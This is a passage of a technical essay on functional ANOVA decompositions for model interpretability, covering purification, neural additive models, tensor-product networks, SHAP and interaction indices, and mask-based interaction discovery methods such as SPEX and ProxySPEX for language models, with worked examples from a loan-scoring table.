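| Columns again | −12.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −19.5 |
| Limit | −16 | 4 | 4 | −16 |

The limit is the hierarchically orthogonal interaction that the exact basis for categories gave earlier.

Lengerich and colleagues give a bound that halves with every sweep over the rows or columns, but this rate can't hold in general. Each sweep of the loan table leaves 60% of the remaining means, the size of the correlation between income and debt. With a correlation of 0.9, each sweep would leave 90%, and shrinking the remainder to a thousandth would take 66 sweeps instead of the 10 implied by the bound. That is still fast for a small table. In their tests on random tables, nearly all the change happened in the first iteration.

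### The weights change the plots

The same table gives an interaction of −10 or −16 for the applicant with high income and high debt, depending on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights for all cells, the proportions in the training data, and a mixture of the two. They recommend the true distribution of the data, but it has to be estimated, which is difficult when many cells of a finely divided table contain few people or none.

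They applied purification to boosted trees trained to imitate COMPAS scores. The choice of weights substantially changed the strength of the main effects. They write in one sentence that it occasionally changed the sign as well, and in another that it did not. An auditor who wants to know whether a characteristic raises or lowers the score would need to check whether the sign depends on the weights.

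For California house prices, the unpurified table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

Purification is less important when the main effects are fitted before the pairs, but it is still necessary. Lengerich and colleagues used a model fitted this way to predict deaths in intensive care. Purification hardly changed the curve for age, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification does not change the model's predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the pair tables.

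### Neural additive models

The same ambiguity arises when small networks replace the tables. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) jointly train one network per input and add up the outputs. After training, they shift each network's curve so that it averages zero over the training data. The model's error was 14% higher than an unrestricted network's on California house prices (0.562 against 0.492) and 5% higher on a credit-score dataset.

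Agarwal and colleagues correctly call the curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. When each network takes a single input, only the heights of the curves are ambiguous, unless some inputs determine others. But a common extension adds a network for every pair of inputs, and then many different sets of curves describe the same calculation exactly. In principle, one could purify these networks too, but this takes more work than purifying a table because each average requires evaluating a pair network at many points.

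### Terms that average zero by construction

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, avoid this extra step with a model called ANOVA-TPNN. It builds every component from smooth steps that average zero. For one input, the step is

φ(x) = 1 − s(x) + c·s(x), with s(x) = σ((x − b)/γ),

where σ is the sigmoid. Training chooses the position b and the width γ. If η is the average of s(x) over the reference distribution, the method sets c = −(1 − η)/η. The average of φ is then

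1 − η + cη = 1 − η − (1 − η) = 0,

whatever b and γ are. When the step is very narrow, φ becomes one of the factors that make up the pure-component trees described earlier.

For a group S, the model multiplies one step for each input and adds up K_S such products:

f_S(x_S) = Σ_k β_k Π_{j∈S} φ_j(x_j).

The factor for each input in S averages to zero over that input, so the component does too. This holds throughout training, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust b, γ and β without further constraints.

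Park and colleagues also prove that enough steps can approximate any component that averages zero and whose slope is bounded. The largest error is at most a constant times

|S| / (K_S^(1/|S|) + 1).

For large K_S, halving this bound takes about twice as many steps for a main effect, four times as many products for a pair and eight times as many for a triple. The proof divides each input's range into equally probable intervals and builds a smoothed staircase over them. It shows that a good approximation exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A network with steep thresholds has a large constant in this bound and may need many products.

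Like ORACLE's centring step, this condition treats the inputs as independent, whereas purification can use their real joint distribution.

### How stable the components are

Park and colleagues trained each model on ten random samples of the same dataset and scored how much its components varied. A score of 0 means all ten versions are identical.

| Data | ANOVA-TPNN, main effects | Neural additive model | ANOVA-TPNN with pairs | Neural additive model with pairs |
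| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California house prices | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Wine quality | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Letter recognition | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.075 |

The comparison also included neural basis models, which build all the curves from shared networks. With pairwise interactions included, ANOVA-TPNN had the most stable components on all nine datasets. With main effects only, it was less stable than another model on just one dataset, letter recognition, where it scored 0.017 and the neural basis model scored 0.014.

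The zero-average condition explains only part of this advantage. Removing it from ANOVA-TPNN with pairs raised the score by 69% on the California data and by 30% on the wine data. When Park and colleagues applied the condition to the neural additive model with pairs after training, its main effect of latitude still scored 0.067, compared with 0.006 for ANOVA-TPNN. They conclude that deep networks vary from one training run to the next and that purification cannot remove this variation.

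Accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful components. The clearest evidence is a test on three artificial functions, in which Park and colleagues ranked components by their average absolute value and checked whether those present in the function ranked above those absent from it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. ANOVA-TPNN scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and the neural additive model with pairs between 0.31 and 0.38. On the first function, the two models had almost the same prediction error (3.483 and 3.474). The comparison is somewhat unfair if the neural additive model's components were not purified first, since main effects hidden in pair functions make irrelevant pairs look important. But someone who reads the plots of an unpurified model would also mistake irrelevant pairs for important ones.

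### Searching for larger interactions

Analysts must list the components of ANOVA-TPNN before training it. With 50 inputs there are 19,600 triples, so they usually stop at pairs. Bayesian-TPNN, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, is a sum of the same products of steps, but the number of products and the inputs in each one are learned from the data.

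Gradient descent can't adjust a set of inputs by a small amount, so the method explores different models by random sampling. It repeatedly makes proposals such as these:

- Remove a product, or add a new one. The new product may have random inputs, or it may use the inputs of an existing product plus one more. The existing product stays in the model.
- Add an input to a product, delete one, or exchange one for another.
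- Adjust the positions, widths and weights of the steps.

The method accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on how well the changed model fits the data and on the model's prior probability, which is lower for models with many products. The final prediction averages over the sampled models, and the spread of their curves gives an interval around each component.

The benefit of larger interactions depends on the dataset. On MADELON, an artificial classification dataset with 500 inputs, Bayesian-TPNN scored 0.854, compared with 0.587 for ANOVA-TPNN, 0.884 for boosted trees and 0.5 for guessing. The strongest component found was an interaction of four inputs, one of about 2.6 billion possible groups of that size. On the abalone and Boston house price datasets, Bayesian-TPNN and ANOVA-TPNN had nearly the same error, so larger interactions brought little benefit there.

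Finding such groups reliably is harder. On three artificial functions with 50 inputs, Bayesian-TPNN scored 0.92 to 1.00 at ranking real interactions above absent ones for pairs of inputs, but 0.74, 0.97 and 0.66 for triples. The search also needs guidance when there are many inputs, so Park and colleagues steer the proposals toward inputs that a separately trained network or set of boosted trees rates as important. This makes interactions among inputs with low ratings easier to miss.

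The order of an interaction can also depend on how the data are coded. On a small dataset about servo motors, the second strongest component joined four inputs: a gain setting and three yes-or-no columns for motor types A, B and C. An engineer would call this a two-way interaction between gain and motor type.

Park and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the sampled components concentrate around the true ones. The proof relies on the same density assumption as Stone's. The motor columns violate this assumption because one motor can't be both type A and type B.

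### Replacing the black box

As with Neural-ANOVA, a company can avoid surrogate error by deploying ANOVA-TPNN itself. The company can also force a curve to only rise or only fall, as a lender might require for some inputs. Using ANOVA-TPNN often reduces accuracy only slightly. With pairs included, it predicted better than an ordinary network on five of Park and colleagues' nine datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. Boosted trees were clearly better on some data, and on California house prices ANOVA-TPNN's error was 13% higher than theirs. The loss in accuracy was large on MADELON, where the important interactions involve more than two inputs.

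The replacement says nothing about how the old network made its decisions, so it can't help someone whom that network has already refused.

The zero-average condition gives each function only one set of components, but it doesn't guarantee that another training run would lead to the same explanation, because several functions may fit the data equally well. Park and colleagues trained a model to classify the people in photographs as male or female from attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". Without further constraints, both attributes made "male" more likely. When the researchers forced both to make "male" less likely, as expected, accuracy changed only from 98.5% to 98.4%. Both versions satisfy the zero-average condition. The attributes overlap so much that their effects probably can't be estimated separately from the data.

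An analyst who only wants to imitate a network can reduce this ambiguity by running the network on input combinations missing from the data, but a company training a replacement usually doesn't have the correct outputs for those combinations.

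## Explaining a single decision with the components

Once a network has a single set of components, explaining one prediction takes no further fitting. The analyst evaluates each component at the input values, and the resulting values add up to the prediction. If the components come from a surrogate, these values add up to the surrogate's prediction instead.

The four nonzero components of the Ishigami function, derived earlier, have these values at three inputs:

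| Component | (π/2, π/2, π) | (π/2, π/2, 0) | (−π/2, π/2, π) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| x₁ | 2.948 | 2.948 | −2.948 |
| x₂ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 7.793 | −1.948 | −7.793 |
| Output | 17.741 | 8 | −3.741 |

At the first input, the output is 14.241 above average, and more than half of that comes from the interaction. Setting x₃ to 0 changes only the interaction, which falls to −1.948 and lowers the output to 8. Changing only x₁, to −π/2, reverses the signs of its main effect and the interaction.

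For the bank's refused applicant, the components sum to a score of 50 + 20 − 10 − 10 = 50, which equals the average. The sum explains the score relative to that average, but doesn't directly explain why it is below the cutoff of 55. To find out what would change the decision, the applicant has to evaluate the components at another input. With low debt, the score would be 50 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 90.

### How SHAP divides the interactions

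Many users want one number per input. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular way to get it. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the participants are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

The rule reveals the inputs one at a time. After each step, it computes m_S, the average output given the inputs revealed so far, and credits the change in m_S to the input just revealed. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

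The Ishigami function has three inputs, so there are six orders. At (π/2, π/2, π), x₂ gets 3.5 in all of them. In half of the orders, x₁ comes before x₃, so x₁ gets 2.948 and x₃ gets the whole interaction of 7.793. In the other half, x₃ comes first and gets 0 because it has no main effect, and x₁ gets 2.948 + 7.793 = 10.741. The averages are 6.845 for x₁ and 3.896 for x₃.

The same reasoning works for any function. Since m_S is the sum of all components inside S, a component f_T enters the total when the last of its inputs is revealed. Each input in T comes last equally often, so each gets an equal part of f_T. The Shapley value of input j is therefore

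φ_j(x) = Σ_{T ∋ j} f_T(x_T) / |T|.

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) derive this formula for three inputs in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. They point out that such an equal division exists for any choice of averages m_S, but that the terms being divided are functional ANOVA components only if the averages treat the inputs as independent. For dependent inputs, Ferrere and colleagues instead divide the hierarchically orthogonal components equally.

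SHAP users often replace the averages with a few baseline applicants. Herren and colleagues show that the result is the average of the scores for the separate baselines. For the refused applicant, the four possible baselines give these scores:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's score | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | +40 | −20 |
| Low income, high debt | 30 | +20 | 0 |
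| High income, low debt | 90 | 0 | −40 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | +15 | −15 |

The components give the same averages, because each input gets half of the interaction of −10.

Shapley proved that only his rule meets a short list of conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable participants must get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate scores. Many versions of the list also require a score of zero for a participant who never changes anything. These conditions are good reasons to divide an interaction equally, but only if every input should get a single score.

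### What a single score hides

An applicant with low income and high debt scores 30, which is the mean of 50, plus main effects of −20 for income and −10 for debt, plus an interaction of +10. The Shapley value of debt is its main effect plus half the interaction, or −10 + 5 = −5. Someone told that debt lowered their score by five points might pay it off and gain nothing, because low-income applicants score 30 at either level of debt. The components show this because the main effect of debt and the interaction cancel.

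Conversely, an input can have a Shapley value of zero even though changing it would change the output. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) uses the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ as an example, where both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, independent averaging gives x₁ a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction with x₂ of −0.8. The Shapley value of x₁ is its main effect plus half the interaction, so it is zero, although raising x₁ by 1 would lower the output by 0.4.

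Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that individual Shapley values do not show whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. For example, x₂ and x₃ have similar scores of 3.5 and 3.896 at the first Ishigami input. The score of x₂ is entirely a main effect, so it does not depend on the other inputs. But x₃ gets its whole score from interaction, and that score becomes −3.896 when x₁ is −π/2.

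Bordt and von Luxburg argue that SHAP compares the prediction with averages over the whole population, so it doesn't describe the function near the input, even though people call it a local explanation. At (π/2, π/2, π), x₁ has the largest Shapley value, but the slope of the output in x₁ is zero. Only x₃ has a nonzero slope, of about 12.4, so a method based on slopes would treat x₃ as the only important input.

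A model without interactions has none of these discrepancies between scores and components, because its Shapley values equal its main effects. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for SHAP with independent averaging, even when the inputs depend on each other. They also check it on an additive model of commuting data, where the scores from the standard SHAP software lie almost exactly on the model's curve.

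### Partial dependence plots and interaction indices

A partial dependence plot of one input shows its independent averages m_j. Hiabu and colleagues note that these equal the constant plus the input's main effect. For x₃ in the Ishigami function, the plot is a flat line at 3.5. A partial dependence plot of two inputs shows the sum of the constant, both main effects and the interaction between the inputs, so a complicated surface doesn't prove that the inputs interact.

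An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one person changes as one input varies and the person's other inputs stay fixed. The curves for x₃ bend up or down depending on x₁, and the flat partial dependence plot is their average.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort explanation methods by how much of the interactions they include. A pure effect is the main effect alone, as in a partial dependence plot. A partial effect adds an equal part of each interaction, as in SHAP. A full effect adds every interaction that involves the input, which gives the difference between the prediction and its average over that input. For debt in the loan table, the three effects are:

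| Applicant | Pure | Partial | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, low debt | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| Low income, high debt | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | +10 | +15 | +20 |
| High income, high debt | −10 | −15 | −20 |

All the numbers are correct, and all of them could appear in a report under the heading "effect of debt".

The partial effect is halfway between the other two whenever a function has no interactions above order two. This can save a lot of computation, because exact Shapley values for 20 inputs generally need more than a million averages m_S, one for each subset of inputs. The SHAP software starts with the subsets that contain a single input and those that leave out a single input. In an example with six inputs, Herren and colleagues found that these 12 subsets are enough to divide pairwise interactions correctly. For 20 inputs there are only 40 such subsets,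 but they are not enough if the network has interactions among three or more inputs.

Shapley interaction indices also score groups of inputs, up to a chosen size. Bordt and von Luxburg compare three of them: their own n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap. All three equal the components if the function has no interactions above that size and the averages are taken as if the inputs were independent. For the Ishigami function, with pairs included, each index would give 2.948, 3.5 and 7.793 at the first input.

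The indices can differ when a function has interactions among more inputs than the scores cover, because each index divides those interactions among the smaller terms differently. Suppose a function has only a three-way interaction, worth 6 at the input in question, and the analyst asks for scores up to pairs. The n-Shapley values give +3 to each of the three pairs and −1 to each single input. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 2 to each pair and 0 to each single input. Both sets of scores add up to 6, although the function has no main effects or pairwise interactions.

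### Regions where the methods agree

Pure, partial and full effects differ only because of interactions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the input space into regions where interactions are as small as possible.

In the loan table, one split by income is enough to make the pure, partial and full effects of debt agree. Low-income applicants all score 30, so debt has no effect on them. High-income applicants average 70, and each scores 20 points above or below that average, depending on debt. The refused applicant's explanation becomes 70 − 20 = 50, and all three effects of debt are −20.

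The split achieves this by changing the reference population. It compares the applicant only with other high-income people, so the effect of income becomes part of the difference between the two regions' averages of 30 and 70. This may be a better answer for an applicant who wonders why others with the same income got a loan, but it no longer shows how much income contributed to the score.

GRANITE finds the regions as follows:

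1. For each input, combine every row's value of that input with every row's values of the others, and record the model's outputs.
2. Use these outputs to calculate the pure and full effects of each input, and measure how much they differ.
3. Try up to 40 split points per input, and choose the split that reduces the difference most.
4. Repeat this inside each region up to a chosen depth, then undo splits that achieved little.

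With 1,000 rows and ten inputs, step 1 takes 10 million evaluations, which the later steps reuse. If the inputs are independent and the method squares the differences, the average squared difference is the sum of the interactions' variances, with each interaction counted once for every input it involves. For the loan table, this average is 200 before the split and 0 after it.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals, using ten inputs describing the time and weather. In a boosted-tree model, the working-day input affected predictions only through interactions. Splitting on it separated the rush-hour peaks of working days from the afternoon peak of other days. For a neural network trained on the same data, one level of splits left 26% of the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence plots, two left 10% and three left 3%. Three levels can produce up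 to eight regions, each with its own plots.

The method can also choose splits that weaken the dependence between inputs, so that independent and conditional averaging agree more closely. For the same network, three levels of splits reduced that disagreement to 11% of its original size.

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works best when effects change abruptly. When effects change smoothly, it may need many regions. In the continuous version of the loan example, cutting the income range in half leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance, and cutting it into four equal parts leaves a sixteenth. Two applicants with almost the same income may also fall on opposite sides of a cut and get noticeably different explanations, even though the network treats them almost identically.

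### Scores, probabilities and decisions

Even when the methods agree, their numbers describe one particular output. In the PRiSM example, two risk factors interacted in the probability but not in the log-odds (the logit). To see how this affects the account of one prediction, suppose a classifier has two inputs, each equally often low or high, and its log-odds are a simple sum:

| Inputs | Log-odds | Probability | Interaction in the log-odds | Interaction in the probability |
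| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both low | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.070 |
| Only the first high | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | +0.070 |
| Only the second high | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | +0.070 |
| Both high | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | −0.070 |

When both inputs are high, the log-odds split into 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the probability splits into 0.8109 + 0.1205 + 0.1205 − 0.0699 = 0.9820. The last term of the probability, −0.0699, is an interaction. It appears because a probability can't exceed 1, so once one input is high, the other has little room to raise it. An explanation in log-odds is often shorter, but most people find probabilities easier to understand. Ferrere and colleagues' picture of how pixels affect the probability of a 3 might have looked different if it had shown the same network's log-odds.

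Explaining the yes-or-no decision instead of the score can change the result more drastically. For the refused applicant's score, the Shapley values of income and debt are +15 and −15, so they seem equally important. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the components sum to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The Shapley values are then +0.125 for income and −0.375 for debt, which makes debt three times as important as income in the same refusal.

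### Causes in the world

The components describe only the network, so a main effect of −10 for high debt doesn't show that debt makes people default. Even the prediction that the applicant would score 90 with low debt assumes that paying off the debt leaves income unchanged. If the applicant sold a rented-out flat to repay the loan, both debt and income would fall.

Researchers call SHAP with independent averaging "interventional", which can mislead. The method intervenes on the network's inputs, and this amounts to intervening on a person's circumstances only under further assumptions about how those circumstances affect each other.

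Hiabu and colleagues used such assumptions to separate the direct effect of sex on salary from the effect of working hours. They simulated salaries that rise by 1 unit per weekly working hour, with an extra 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30. A boosted-tree model trained on these data predicted a pay gap of 29.8 units. Retraining it without the workers' sex left the gap unchanged, because working hours carried nearly the same information. Removing every component that involved sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units due to the difference in hours.

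This result can be interpreted causally because the researchers built the data and knew that sex affected salary both directly and through hours. They also applied the method to a real income dataset, where the gap in the model's predictions fell from 0.13 to 0.05. The causal structure of those data is unknown, so the remaining 0.05 can't be attributed to legitimate differences. Employers might, for example, have given women fewer hours.

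### The network's internal computation

The components also don't reveal how the network arrives at its output. The product x₁x₂ equals

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

One network might multiply two inputs directly, while another squares their sum and their difference, subtracts the second square from the first, and divides by four. Both have the same components because the definition uses only the outputs. No unit inside the second network has to compute a main effect or the interaction. To find out which method a network uses, one has to look at its weights and internal activations.

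A simple procedure can also have complicated components. Bordt and von Luxburg examined a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the label of a new case from the labels of the most similar training examples. The classifier had a very high degree of interaction, although anyone can follow one of its predictions by looking at the examples it used.

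## Images and text: decomposing over masked parts

The components so far describe inputs with fixed meanings, such as income or debt, but what a pixel shows changes from one photograph to the next. Pixel 300 may be sky in one picture and a dog's ear in another, so we would learn little from its main effect averaged over many photographs. The 40th word of a prompt has the same problem. Compressing the image or text to a few numbers first doesn't help much, because those numbers have no obvious meaning either, as in Kim and colleagues' tests of ORACLE on such features.

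The analyst fixes one image or text, divides it into K parts (patches, words or sentences), and runs the network with some of the parts removed. Each part becomes a binary input, kept or removed, and the decomposition describes how the output depends on which parts are present. The explanation is local, so each new image or text needs its own decomposition.

### The parity expansion

A mask specifies which of the K parts are kept and which are removed, so there are 2^K possible masks. Under the usual reference distribution, each part has probability ½ of being kept, independently of the others. Ferrere and colleagues point out that real yes-or-no data rarely follow this distribution, but here the analyst draws the masks, so the inputs are independent by design and need no correction for dependence.

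Let s_j be +1 if the mask keeps part j and −1 if it removes it. The component for a group S is then

f_S = c_S Π_{j∈S} s_j, with c_S = (1/2^K) Σ_m f(m) Π_{j∈S} s_j(m),

where the sum runs over all masks m and f(m) is the network's output for mask m. The product is +1 if the mask removes an even number of the parts in S and −1 if it removes an odd number, hence the name parity expansion. Mathematicians also call it a Fourier expansion. Each component is now described by a single number instead of a curve, and its variance is c_S².

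Suppose a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not good". It returns 0 with neither word, −0.2 with "not" alone, 1 with "good" alone, and −0.8 with both. The average is 0, and the formula gives −0.5 for "not", 0.1 for "good" and −0.4 for the pair:

| Words kept | "not" | "good" | Pair | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
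| "good" | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Both | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The variance is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.42, and the pair accounts for 38% of it. Dividing the pair's effect equally between the words, as SHAP does with interactions, would give "good" a score of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A reader would then think the network treats "good" as mildly negative.

### Variance shares for image regions

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied Sobol' indices to masked images. They divided the image into an 11 × 11 grid and faded each of the 121 regions toward a fixed colour by a random amount between 0 and 1. The parity formula doesn't apply to these graded inputs, but pick-freeze does. With 32 rows per sample, estimating the total share of every region takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 evaluations.

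If a region's total share is much larger than its main-effect share, the region matters mostly through interactions. In a picture of cats, the tufts on the ears were important, but only in combination with an eye. The shares don't show which regions interact, and checking all 7,260 pairs of regions would take many more evaluations. They also have no sign, so a region that lowers the score for "cat" looks the same as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore tested a variant that takes its sign from the effect of removing each region by itself.

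Fel and colleagues evaluated the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and recording how quickly the network's confidence fell. On the image network ResNet50V2, their method scored 0.121, where lower is better. RISE, an earlier method that averages over random masks, scored 0.127 with 8,000 evaluations, and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.123. On the other three networks, their method did somewhat worse than Integrated Gradients (0.109 against 0.095 on VGG16, for example), although they conclude that it matches Integrated Gradients. The test replaces deleted pixels with grey, so it favours methods that predict how the network reacts to grey holes.

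### Finding the large interactions in a long text

A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words and 20.7 million triples, far too many to estimate one at a time. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming sparsity, meaning that nearly all coefficients are close to zero and the large ones involve only a few words each.

The method chooses its masks so that the large coefficients reveal which words they belong to:

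1. Connect each word at random to about half of eight switches. Flipping a switch reverses every word connected to it, from kept to removed or back. The switches have 256 settings, which give 256 masks.
2. Run the network on these masks. On so few masks, many parity products are identical, so the outputs reveal only the sums of their coefficients. In effect, all 2^K coefficients fall into 256 bins.
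3. Run the masks again with a chosen set of words reversed. This changes the sign of c_S if the set contains an odd number of the words in S. After several such runs, the pattern of sign changes in a bin identifies the group S with the large coefficient.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from their bins, and look for others that they were hiding.

In "not good", reversing either word changes the signs of that word's coefficient and the pair's, so only the pair's coefficient changes sign both times. Reversing one word at a time would take K runs, but an error-correcting code needs only about 5 log₂ K and tolerates a few wrong signs.

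Two large coefficients may fall into the same bin, so the method repeats the procedure with three random sets of connections. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has a 68% chance of having a bin to itself in one set and a 97% chance in at least one of the three sets. For texts of 467 to 973 words, the design takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 evaluations. If each evaluation took a tenth of a second, explaining one answer would take a little over an hour.

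An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers used the anchored decomposition, with the fully masked text as its baseline. Kang and colleagues report that this algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. An anchored pairwise interaction is computed from only four model outputs, however long the text is, whereas a parity coefficient averages over the outputs for all masks.

They tested SPEX on film reviews (with a small classifier, DistilBERT) and on two question-answering datasets (with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters). For the questions, the output was how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. The table shows the proportion of the variance that each surrogate reproduced on new random masks:

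| Data | Parts | SPEX | Best method that lists all interactions up to some order | Best additive method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | Not feasible | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | Not feasible | 0.59 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 256–511 words | 0.48 | Not feasible | 0.44 |
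| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | Not feasible | 0.53 |

For short inputs, listing every interaction worked about as well as SPEX or better, so SPEX is mainly useful for long ones. Even there, its improvement over an additive surrogate ranges from slight to considerable. Since the masks are independent, the last column also estimates the main effects' total share of the variance. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, the estimate is 62%.

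For these reviews, SPEX kept about 100 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. This is limited evidence for sparsity, because the method looks only for coefficients that stand out in their bins, and the missing 24% of the variance may be spread over a great many small interactions. However, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the sparsity assumption, reporting that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are relatively large and that the vast majority are close to zero.

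Some of the interactions SPEX finds are easy to interpret. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction joined exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as needed to answer the question. Kang and colleagues also examined a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered it wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

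### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of evaluations by also assuming that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same parts. They noticed this pattern in SPEX surrogates for film reviews and captioned images. When they removed one part from each group with one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

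This figure somewhat overstates how well the pattern holds. Removing the only word from a one-word group leaves the constant, so if the constant is among the largest coefficients, every one-word group counts as a success. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller group to be present, fell as the list of largest coefficients grew but still supported the pattern.

Decision trees suit this structure because they build interactions one split at a time. ProxySPEX draws random masks, records the network's outputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It then calculates the trees' parity coefficients exactly, much as the earlier sums over boxes gave exact averages for trees.

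For example, a tree for "not good" might split on "not" first and "good" second. Let s be +1 if "good" is present and −1 if it isn't. Without "not", the scores are 0 when "good" is absent and 1 when it is present, or 0.5 + 0.5s. With "not", they are −0.2 and −0.8, or −0.5 − 0.3s. The average of the two expressions is 0.1s, so the coefficient of "good" is 0.1. Subtracting the first expression from the second and halving the result gives −0.5 − 0.4s, so the coefficient of "not" is −0.5 and that of the pair is −0.4.

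The method keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations for an input with 100 parts, and that ProxySPEX matches its fidelity with about a tenth as many. Running time fell by less, roughly threefold for film reviews and fivefold for captioned images, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, they report that ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15% to 25% better than a sparse additive surrogate's.

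ProxySPEX does badly when large interactions have no smaller ones beneath them. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions. Tree fitting selects each split for how much it immediately reduces the error, and in a pure five-way interaction no single split reduces it. If a language model had such an interaction, ProxySPEX could miss it even though SPEX might find it.

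### What the masked inputs represent

AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes both methods as attribution through ablation, or measuring influence by removing something. The main objection is that removal creates inputs unlike anything the network normally receives. When each word of a 500-word review is kept with probability ½, nearly all masks keep between 215 and 285 words. The shares therefore describe the network's behaviour on half-blank texts, but the person who wants an explanation wants to know about the complete review. A surrogate can have high fidelity over these masks and still be wrong about the original review.

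The probability of keeping a word can change the explanation considerably. If we keep each word of "not good" with probability 0.9 instead of ½, the pair's share falls from 38% to 7%. The average effect of adding "good" also changes from raising the score by 0.2 to lowering it by 0.44, because "not" is nearly always there.

Fel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied their method to film reviews. They evaluated it for the language model BERT on a word-deletion test, where lower scores are better. Their method scored 0.662 when it deleted about half the words, while simply removing one word at a time scored 0.531. Deleting only about 5% of the words improved their method's score to 0.527. They explain that deleting half the words often removed the ones that supported the decision.

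The result also depends on what replaces a removed part. Fel and colleagues deleted words, while Kang and colleagues replaced them with the token for an unknown word. For images, Fel and colleagues faded regions to a fixed colour and Kang and colleagues blurred them. Fading part of a black cat to black would barely change the image, so that part would seem unimportant whatever the network had learned about cats.

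If a different replacement for "good" changed the score of "not" alone from −0.2 to −0.6 and left the other three scores the same, the coefficients would become −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. The pair's share would fall from 38% to 18%, even though the network and the complete phrase are unchanged and the phrase still scores −0.8.

One reply is that every functional ANOVA depends on a reference distribution, including one over masks. I think this is right, but the analyst must then report what replaces a masked part and the probability of keeping a part, and preferably try several of each. If the surrogate is good, changing the probability takes no further evaluations, because the surrogate's formula covers all masks and the components can be recomputed from it by algebra. However, the surrogate may be inaccurate near the complete text, since it was fitted almost entirely to half-blank texts. Filling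 each gap with a plausible word would produce more natural texts, but the explanation would also depend on the words chosen.

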